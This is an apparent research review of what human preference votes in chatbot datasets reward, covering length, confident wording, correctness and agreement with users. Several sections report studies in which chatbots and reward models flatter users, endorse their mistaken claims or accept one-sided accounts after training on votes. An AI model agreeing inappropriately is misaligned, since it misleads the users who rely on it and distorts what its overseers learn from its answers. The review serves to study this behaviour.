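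Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that LLM judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A ranking of the same answers by LLM judges would therefore penalize ethical refusals less than Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes does.

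## Do voters prefer answers that agree with them?

Voters prefer answers that agree with them, though only slightly on average. The advantage is about 11 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 9 on Chatbot Arena and close to zero in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless because the user was right. On Chatbot Arena, however, voters sometimes also seem to reward chatbots for endorsing claims that needed correction, which is more worrying.

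### Early evidence from HH-RLHF

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that training chatbots on human judgments would lead them to give pleasing but flawed answers. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this with their regression on GPT-4's labels for 15,000 HH-RLHF comparisons.

Agreement with the voter was among the strongest predictors of the 23 features, though assertiveness ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also had an advantage. No feature changed an answer's predicted chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 per cent. On Chatbot Arena, one standard deviation of extra length has an effect of about that size.

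The regression was Bayesian, so it started from an assumption, here that most weights are close to zero, and revised it in light of the votes. This limits the influence of chance patterns, but it also makes real effects look smaller, so agreement may matter slightly more than estimated.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 counted agreement with the user's preferences as well as with their beliefs. Suggesting a lentil curry to a vegetarian would therefore get the same label as endorsing a conspiracy theory the user believes in, even though the suggestion isn't flattery.

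Including truthfulness in the regression only partly solves this. The regression adds up the weights of the features, and agreement gets the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so the result can't show whether voters want a chatbot to agree with their mistakes.

### Judging the user's claim as well as the answer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed this problem in October 2026 by labelling whether each claim deserved agreement. In one of their examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to destroy the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from multiple accounts. Telling the tenant that the plan is just sharing what happened would be inappropriate agreement, because it endorses fake reviews. A better answer would sympathise, suggest one honest review and mention the housing authorities.

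The researchers had an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, label each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. The judge then sorted the chatbot's response to the claim into one of seven types:

| Score | Type of response | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge | Clearly disputes the claim |
| 1 | Soft challenge | Disputes it gently |
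| 2 | Clarifying questions | Asks for more information |
| 3 | Neutral | Takes no side |
| 4 | Omission | Leaves out a relevant concern |
| 5 | Implicit validation | Signals agreement without stating it |
| 6 | Explicit validation | Openly endorses the claim |

An answer can implicitly validate a user's claim while appearing balanced. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, an answer that describes the science as complex and still debated supports a claim that researchers have firmly rejected.

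The score measures only how far an answer sides with the user. A separate yes-or-no label identifies inappropriate agreement, based on the type of response and whether the claim is valid. An answer that explicitly endorses a true claim therefore scores 6 but is not labeled inappropriate.

Three of the researchers checked the judge's yes-or-no labels. In all 24 cases where the judge differed from their majority verdict, it had labeled agreement inappropriate when most of the researchers considered it acceptable. These cases made up about one in six of the judge's "inappropriate" labels, so some of the agreement it labels inappropriate is borderline. The three researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on their labels, so the test doesn't show how often independent readers would agree. In a second test, the judge's labels matched five experts' joint verdict on 92 of 99 new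 examples.

### How often the more agreeable answer wins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user had made at least one claim. They then calculated

gap = P(winner is more agreeable) − P(winner is less agreeable)

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap (points) | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, leaving out equal pairs |
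|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. With two other LLM judges, the gaps were in the same direction.

On Chatbot Arena, the gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreement is slightly smaller than the 10-point gap that Findeis and colleagues found for confident statements. The comparison is rough because Bhattacharjee and colleagues used only conversations in which the user made a claim. Neither figure is adjusted for length or for which chatbot wrote the answer.

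In Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four answers, and they rarely differed in how much they agreed with the user. This similarity reduces the gap but doesn't fully explain why it is small, because the more agreeable answer won only 52 per cent of the time even when the answers did differ. Language doesn't fully explain it either, since the gap was 0.7 points in the English part of the dataset.

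### When the user is wrong

If voters simply liked flattery, they should favor agreement even when the user's claim is false or poorly supported. If they were rewarding chatbots for recognising that the user was right, the gap should shrink or reverse for such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report gaps for several combinations of validity and subject:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
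|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |
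| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that voters prefer agreement mainly where agreement is often appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this conclusion reasonably well, since the gap is about 15 points for valid claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Community Alignment also fits, since most of its gaps for doubtful claims are negative. Chatbot Arena fits much less well, because its largest gap is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

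That 23.4-point gap is uncertain. The researchers give no margins of error and include any combination with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, half of them differing in agreement, chance alone could move a gap by about 14 points in either direction. Chatbot Arena conversations contained 2.5 claims on average, and the researchers classified each conversation by its least valid claim, so one they classified as invalid could also contain claims that deserved agreement.

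Refusals may also account for part of the gap. A chatbot that objects to a user's moral claim may also decline to help, and ethical refusals do very badly on Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not adjust for refusals. A voter who rejected an answer that both objected and refused may have minded the lack of help more than the disagreement.

The yes-or-no labels allow a broader test, because they cover every kind of claim. The judge also labelled inappropriate pushback, which means strongly challenging a claim that is valid. The next table covers pairs in which only one of the two answers had the fault:

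| Fault | Dataset | Only the winner had it | Only the loser had it | Win rate of the answer with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate agreement | HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Inappropriate agreement | Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Inappropriate agreement | Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |
| Inappropriate pushback | HH-RLHF | 5.9% | 8.5% | 41% |
| Inappropriate pushback | Chatbot Arena | 2.2% | 6.3% | 26% |
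| Inappropriate pushback | Community Alignment | 1.1% | 1.7% | 39% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that winning answers were only slightly more likely than losing ones to agree inappropriately. The gap is about 2 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and in HH-RLHF, and almost zero in Community Alignment. But these gaps are small mainly because in at least 80 per cent of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, it won 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, close to the 59 per cent for agreement in general, and 55 per cent of the time on Chatbot Arena. Voters in these two datasets therefore favored inappropriate agreement, though we can't tell whether they wanted it or didn't notice it was inappropriate.

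Chatbot Arena voters reacted much more strongly to answers that wrongly contradicted the user, which won only 26 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of being corrected when one is right. Still, training a chatbot on these votes rewards agreement whether the user is right or wrong, and gives it little incentive to correct the user unless it is confident.

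The preference also depended on how the user phrased the claim. The judge rated each user's openness to disagreement, which was low if they were defensive or clearly wanted validation, and high if they invited criticism. On Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8 points when openness was low and 13.4 when it was high. For unverifiable claims, it was 17.2 and 5.3. When open users made invalid claims, the gap was −3.5. This might mean that people who ask for correction prefer answers that correct them, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

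Voters were not consistently more careful when more was at stake. As the potential harm from wrong agreement went from low to high, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena. High-stakes conversations may also differ in other ways, such as being more emotional.

### Personal advice and emotional support

Many claims in personal conversations are impossible to check, so some researchers instead study social sycophancy, which is excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for it in answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, 946 from PRISM and the rest from UltraFeedback and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

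Preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. The researchers found no difference in how often answers recommended indirect action or accepted the user's framing of the situation. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the paper's 2026 version covers four datasets and finds that social sycophancy is significantly more common in preferred answers, but that the differences are small.

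These results fit the more charitable reading of the votes fairly well. Comforting someone who is upset is often right, whereas accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel is closer to the harmful kind of agreement. But the statistical test treated the preferred and rejected answers as two separate groups, even though each pair responded to the same request. Such a test can easily miss a small difference, so voters may still have slightly preferred answers that accepted the user's framing.

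*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, points more towards a preference for flattery. It brought back 530 of the original participants two years later. For each of four topics, including their emotional wellbeing, participants wrote an opening prompt, chose the best of four chatbots' answers, and then continued talking to all four before ranking and rating them.

GPT-5.4 scored the chatbots' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which the researchers defined as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. It also scored three other traits: how specific the answers were, how opinionated they were, and how much the chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user. The table shows the estimated effect of one extra point of sycophancy, with the other three traits held fixed:

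| Outcome | Without length | With length |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being chosen after the opening answers | +15% | +10% |
| Odds of being ranked best after the conversation | +31% | +18% |
| Rating after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100 | +2.73 points | +2.25 points |

All six estimates are statistically significant, though the 10 per cent figure only barely. Sycophantic chatbots also tended to write more, which accounts for part of the association. With length included, 18 per cent higher odds would give a chatbot a 54 per cent chance of being preferred to an otherwise equal rival. Specificity mattered more than sycophancy. One extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher.

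The opening choice is the easiest of the three outcomes to interpret, because participants made it before the conversations diverged. After several turns, enjoyment could lead to agreement rather than result from it, because a participant who is enjoying a conversation may say more that the chatbot can agree with.

The regressions also don't control for which chatbot wrote each answer. Two of the four chatbots were both more sycophantic and more popular than the others, so any other advantage they had could inflate the estimates. Nobody checked whether the participants' claims deserved agreement, so the results depend on how GPT-5.4 scored excessive agreement. Its scores were very similar when the researchers ran it again, but they could still be wrong.

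### What a chatbot can learn from a small gap

A weak preference among voters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot, because training favors whichever answer scores higher. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user and a reward model scores it 0.1 higher. The model then predicts that people will choose the agreeing answer 52.5 per cent of the time, but a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the agreeing one every time. In practice, other features also affect the scores, and developers usually limit how much training can change the chatbot.

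A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from agreement that was deserved. Take 1,000 invented votes in which one answer agrees with the user and the other does not:

| User's claim | Votes | Wins for the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 540 (60%) |
| Wrong | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 (58%) |

These voters prefer to be corrected when they are wrong. But a reward model that can't detect when a user is wrong will learn only the overall pattern and add a bonus of about 0.32 whenever an answer agrees with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern and suggest checking how many valid and invalid claims a dataset contains, then reweighting it before training. They did not train a chatbot on the votes they analysed, so they could not test whether reweighting would help.

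PRISM-X did include such training. It trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, directly on the original PRISM preferences, without a separate reward model. One version learned from everyone's preferences together, while the other also learned to adapt to each participant. These were the two more popular chatbots, and they scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the chatbots without this training. The increase is noticeable, since even the most sycophantic chatbot averaged 3.09. In conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic absent from the training data, the increase was about 0.4.

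This is better evidence of cause and effect than the vote analyses because the researchers changed the training themselves. Training on PRISM preferences made this model more sycophantic, as rated by an LLM judge. The model didn't necessarily learn this from people preferring agreement, since training also made its answers longer, and longer answers may leave more room for praise.

Larger models have shown less consistent effects. Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, whose training data included HH-RLHF. They had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers increased, the chosen one less often agreed with a user's wrong suggestion or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

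By contrast, Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat users' mistakes about poets and to praise writing that users said they liked. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

Sharma and colleagues also had the reward model compare three kinds of answer to 266 common misconceptions: a persuasive endorsement, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction over the endorsement, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

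The 95 per cent figure probably exaggerates the preference for agreement itself. The bare corrections gave no further details, while the researchers had selected the endorsements for being convincing, so the reward model may have been responding to detail or good writing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how a small bias in scoring can build up over training. They used scores from an LLM judge instead of human votes, and picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that tended to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of a small chatbot with grading instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.9 per cent compared with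 36.9). Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show that friendly instructions generally make chatbots sycophantic.

Chatbots can also become more sycophantic without further training. When the same researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 chatbots. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot's flattery may therefore come from what it has been told about the user as well as from what it learned from votes.

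## Do votes track whether an answer is correct?

Voters tend to prefer correct answers, but many overlook factual errors. In one experiment, crowdworkers penalised a correct answer for being short about twice as heavily as a longer answer for containing several major errors. Clinicians who compared medical answers did much better, nearly always voting for the answer they rated as more accurate.

### Why most regressions leave out correctness

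Checking whether an answer is correct requires solving the problem, running the code or looking up the facts. This is slow, and arena datasets contain hundreds of thousands of answers. Many prompts, such as a request for a birthday poem, have no right answer.

Embeddings are a poor way to tell whether an answer is correct. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives some information about the two cities, but little about which claim is true. This is one reason Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. They kept prompts they were unsure about, so some factual questions probably remain in their data.

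Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label correctness when they found an advantage for truthful answers in HH-RLHF. But an LLM judge can make the same mistake as the chatbot, or be misled by the same convincing explanation as the voter. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know where those errors are without relying on a judge.

### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions that most people could judge, such as how to deal with stress. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer of about 100 words, three versions with factual errors, and two factually correct versions that imitated a learner of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes. It also wrote a 50-word version of each, making 12 kinds of answer in total. The researchers read every answer and edited any that lacked the requested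 errors.

The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. For example, one answer about stress recommends sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a made-up professional. The major errors were much easier to spot, as in another answer that recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

Two groups compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie. The first group, 377 crowdworkers in the United States with long and nearly perfect work records, judged all 5,280 pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. The second group, 20 "experts", judged 200 of the pairs. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not necessarily specialists in the subjects of the questions.

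Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same 400-point scale as arena rankings. Each kind of answer started at 1,000.

| Kind of answer | Words | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1,029 |
| One minor factual error | 100 | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 100 | 1,032 | 1,024 |
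| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 100 | 1,041 | 1,138 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 100 | 1,015 | 1,108 |

Both groups rated the full-length correct answers highest. Crowdworkers rated answers of the same length with several major errors 66 points lower, and correct answers of half the length 121 points lower. Experts rated them 270 and 133 points lower, respectively. If a tie counts as half a win, these ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one of the same length with major errors 59 per cent of the time among crowdworkers and 83 per cent among experts.

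The crowdworkers' ratings only partly support Wu and Aji's main conclusion, that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are short or ungrammatical. The crowdworkers rated answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, but only 10 points above ungrammatical ones. Each kind of answer appeared in 880 of their comparisons, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap.

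For experts, the conclusion holds only when an answer has a single minor error. They rated answers with major errors far below the short and ungrammatical ones. Expert ratings are less certain because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. By a rough calculation, chance could move a single rating by 60 points, far too little to explain the 270-point penalty for major errors.

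The crowdworkers may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and cared more about detail. In a second round, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowdworkers rated short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct ones (955 and 963), while the experts gave them 787 and 1,040. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have missed the errors. Few people would need to look up whether ten cups of coffee relieve stress, so the most likely reason is that many crowdworkers did not read carefully.

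The LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, had a different weakness. Both penalised grammatical mistakes more heavily than major errors, although they penalised major errors more heavily than the experts did, by 621 and 341 points respectively.

This experiment doesn't show how many errors arena voters miss. They choose their own questions, so they may know more about the subject or care more about the answer than a crowdworker does. But they may miss errors that they believe themselves, which would fit the slight preference for inappropriate agreement on Chatbot Arena. Current chatbots also make subtler mistakes than Floga, and these are harder to catch.

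### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that raters miss more errors when an answer sounds confident. The researchers gave chatbots hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The chatbots summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves.

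The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers, seemingly because they took expressions of doubt as signs of error.

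This is stronger evidence than a correlation between tone and votes, because the researchers changed the tone on purpose. But changing the tone also changed the content, since a chatbot that sounds unsure writes a different answer, so the result depends on the researchers' own checks being right. They knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. They also left out refusals, which rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent under the cautious instruction.

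On Chatbot Arena, answers with more confident statements have a small advantage, which may come partly from errors that voters don't notice. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality rating. They could not tell how much of the correlation arose because assertive wording raised the ratings and how much because better answers sounded more assertive.

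They also found some evidence that training on human preferences makes chatbots more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Command 52B when their answers had the same quality rating. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten types of error lowers a rating. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for these errors, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less.

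The labels for factual errors were less reliable than the labels for refusals. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random labelling mistakes push a feature's weight towards zero, so factual errors would have a smaller weight than refusals even if people cared equally about getting an answer and about whether it is true.

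People's opinion of an answer can also affect how many errors they report. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They probably decided the answers were bad and then assumed they contained errors.

These experiments used 2023 models, which were far weaker than current ones. Those models' errors may have been more frequent and easier to find, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. People's tendency to trust confident wording depends less on the models, and there is no obvious reason it would have disappeared.

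### Clinicians' votes on medical answers

Specialists should be better at noticing errors in their own field. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 votes by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. On MOOVE, a platform for evaluating medical chatbots, the clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each one. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. A negative score meant an answer was misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable.

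Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. In 39 per cent of votes, the chosen answer was no more accurate than the rejected one, according to the voting clinician's own ratings. But this figure consists almost entirely of ties. The next table separates them, using about 5,200 comparisons for accuracy and harmlessness and 3,800 for the other two qualities:

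| Quality | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower | Win rate of the higher-scoring answer, leaving out equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |

When clinicians judged one answer more accurate than the other, they voted for it 97 per cent of the time, which suggests that their votes closely follow their judgments of accuracy. A clinician who thinks two answers are equally accurate has to choose between them for some other reason.

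The 97 per cent figure probably overstates how well votes track correctness. The same person voted and rated the answers, and may have rated an answer as more accurate because they already preferred it, much like the crowdworkers who found errors in answers to the wrong prompt. Clinicians also agreed with each other less about accuracy than about several other qualities, so their ratings are not a reliable measure of whether an answer is correct.

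Elhassan and colleagues also used regressions to compare how well different features predict the votes. On a measure where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, together scored 0.588. All the features together scored 0.731.

The researchers take this to mean that surface features influence votes slightly more than safety does. That interpretation depends on counting completeness as a surface feature, but a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous. The two groups of features overlap so much that the small difference between their scores is weak evidence of which matters more to clinicians.

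The results for whole models look worse than those for single votes:

| Model | Preference rank | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Across the 12 models with published scores, preference is almost unrelated to the rate of harmlessness failures (negative ratings), with a correlation of about −0.06. One of the paper's charts shows a correlation of −0.61, but this does not match the figures in the paper's main table.

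Preference can be unrelated to failure rates even if clinicians nearly always choose the safer answer, because the models did not all answer the same cases. Clinicians vote between two answers to the same case, but a model's failure rate is averaged over all the cases it received. Models that can read images also had to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), and 86.9 per cent of all answers about ECGs failed on accuracy, so a model could win most of its ECG votes and still get most of the ECGs wrong.

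GPT-OSS did not answer questions with images, so ECGs cannot explain its high failure rate. But each specialty chose which models to test, so GPT-OSS may have received harder cases than the other models. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the failure rates to compare models directly.

The ECG cases also show that doctors can't learn from votes whether the best model is safe to use, even if voters rank the models perfectly. If the models' errors were independent, both answers would be inaccurate in about three quarters of ECG pairs, and each of those votes would still have a winner.

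Longer answers tended to win on MOOVE, as they do elsewhere, but they were also less accurate. About 50 per cent of their ratings were accuracy failures, compared with 24 per cent for shorter answers. Voters may have rewarded length despite the errors, or long answers may have come more often from difficult cases, where both models struggled. Accuracy failures were also more common for long case descriptions (39 per cent) than for short ones (24 per cent).

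### Mathematics, logic and code

Correctness should matter most for questions with a definite answer. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) selected 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Three LLM judges scored the answers on 12 qualities, and the researchers scored a sample themselves. They then trained a program to predict the votes from these scores and measured how much each quality contributed to its predictions.

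| Who scored the answers | Correctness, Chatbot Arena | Plausibility, Chatbot Arena | Correctness, MT-Bench | Plausibility, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | Below 5th |
| OLMo 32B | 1st | 4th | 3rd | Below 5th |
| The researchers | 4th | 2nd | 1st | Below 5th |

Correctness was among the four most influential qualities in every case, which suggests that voters take it into account. People who ask a mathematics question may already know the answer or be able to check it.

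Plausibility also ranked high on Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues define it as whether an explanation sounds right, regardless of truth. Correct explanations usually sound right too, so it is unclear from these votes whether people checked the answer or just found it convincing. The correctness scores are also uncertain, because the LLM judges sometimes made factual errors. The votes are old, cast when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first version of Claude were the strongest models in the data.

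A 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. ChatGPT's answers contained errors 52 per cent of the time, yet readers preferred them in 39 per cent of comparisons. Kabir and colleagues attribute those preferences to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Readers did not prefer ChatGPT in the other 61 per cent of comparisons, so the figures don't mean that they were indifferent to errors.

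### Accuracy as a reason for voting

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer likely reasons for 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4o listed accuracy as a reason for 28.5 per cent of the votes, less often than clarity (48.2 per cent) or thoroughness (39.2 per cent). It gave two reasons for most votes.

To check these reasons, the researchers showed 50 people a sample of the answers and told them which one had won. The participants chose GPT-4o's explanation from a list more than 70 per cent of the time. This makes the explanations plausible, but neither GPT-4o nor the participants had cast the original votes. Both may have chosen accuracy because it is a sensible reason to prefer an answer, whether or not the original voter considered it.

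PRISM participants rated their reasons for choosing an answer on a 100-point scale. Being factual and informative averaged 79.4, while helpfulness and good writing each averaged 82.6. People therefore say that accuracy matters to them, and there is little reason to doubt it, but they can act on this preference only if they can tell which answer is more accurate.

### What makes an answer seem factual?

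PRISM participants also rated how factual and informative their chosen answer was. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with how the chosen answer differed from the alternatives. With the other measured features held fixed, an answer that was longer by one standard deviation was rated 0.09 standard deviations higher. The increase was only 0.01 for informational density, measured as the count of numbers and capitalised words, such as names, per 100 words.

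Participants' impressions of factuality were therefore more closely associated with an answer's length than with its density of specific details, though even the association with length was small. Neither measure has much to do with truth, since an answer full of invented dates also has a high informational density. The survey question also combined "factual" with "informative", and longer answers often contain more information, so participants may have been right about informativeness.

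Wu and Aji avoid this ambiguity by collecting separate accuracy ratings. Their 100-word and 50-word correct answers contained no factual errors, but crowdworkers rated the longer ones 93 points higher for accuracy, and experts, who were fairly good at spotting errors, rated them 140 points higher.

### How a ranking can be right when voters miss most errors

Arena rankings broadly agree with tests that have answer keys, as the French ranking did with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They can agree even if voters overlook most errors, because a ranking combines thousands of votes.

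Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of factual questions correctly and model B answers 70 per cent correctly, with independent errors. When only one answer is right, voters notice the error 30 per cent of the time and choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose at random. The correct answer then wins 65 per cent of these votes:

| Which model is correct | Share of questions | Win rate for A |
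|---|---|---|
| Only A | 27% | 65% |
| Only B | 7% | 35% |
| Both or neither | 66% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 53% |

A's lead is small because voters miss 70 per cent of the errors that could help them decide, and because most questions don't separate the models. But with 10,000 votes, a win rate of 53 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance, so A would almost certainly rank first. In practice, stronger models may also write clearer and more relevant answers, so voters could prefer the more accurate model without checking any facts.

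A difference in length could reverse the same small lead. If B's answers were also one standard deviation longer than A's, and length had the weight that LMSYS found on Chatbot Arena, A's win rate would fall to about 47 per cent, and B, the less accurate model, would rank higher.

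## Do the estimates hold across datasets and kinds of conversation?

Direct, well-structured answers tend to win in most of the datasets compared so far. Jokes, informal language and criticism win votes in some datasets and lose them in others. Even within one arena, a feature's weight can change with the task or the conversation's length.

### The same features in five datasets

The components that Movva and colleagues found are hard to compare across datasets, because they used a separate network for each one. "Informal" might mean swearing in one dataset and exclamation marks in another. They therefore chose twelve features general enough to occur in several datasets, and measured them the same way in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit.

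The researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of answers from each dataset. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, labelled which answer in each pair showed more of each feature. They used these labels to estimate the win-rate change for each feature in each dataset, again holding answer length equal. They left out any feature that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of a dataset's pairs.

Using one judge and one set of definitions removes an important source of disagreement between studies, but differences between chatbots can still confound the estimates.

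Movva and colleagues report that two kinds of feature consistently predict winning: direct, on-topic answers, and structured formatting instead of paragraphs. The components they had discovered earlier also link directness to winning. Concise, direct advice gained 31 points on Reddit. Practical suggestions that didn't turn the request into a social or philosophical critique gained 36 in Community Alignment. Giving advice straight away instead of asking clarifying questions gained 7 in HH-RLHF. These gains are not comparable because each component is defined differently.

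The evidence that formatting helps comes from fewer datasets. HH-RLHF has no component for layout, and one in PRISM shows a slight effect in the opposite direction, with a gain of 5 points for answers without lists or step-by-step instructions. Chen and colleagues found a small positive weight for lists and headings in PRISM, so the direction of the effect there may depend on the method. PRISM's answers are also short, so they have little content to organise into lists.

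Other features change sign:

| Feature | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a flippant joke instead of giving substantive advice | Chatbot Arena, Reddit | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Uses an informal, expressive tone | Chatbot Arena, Reddit | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Takes a critical stance and stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM participants disliked it, and that dislike was the largest effect of all. Findeis and colleagues found the same split over casual language using a different judge and their own list of traits, though they found that both groups favored longer and more factually correct answers.

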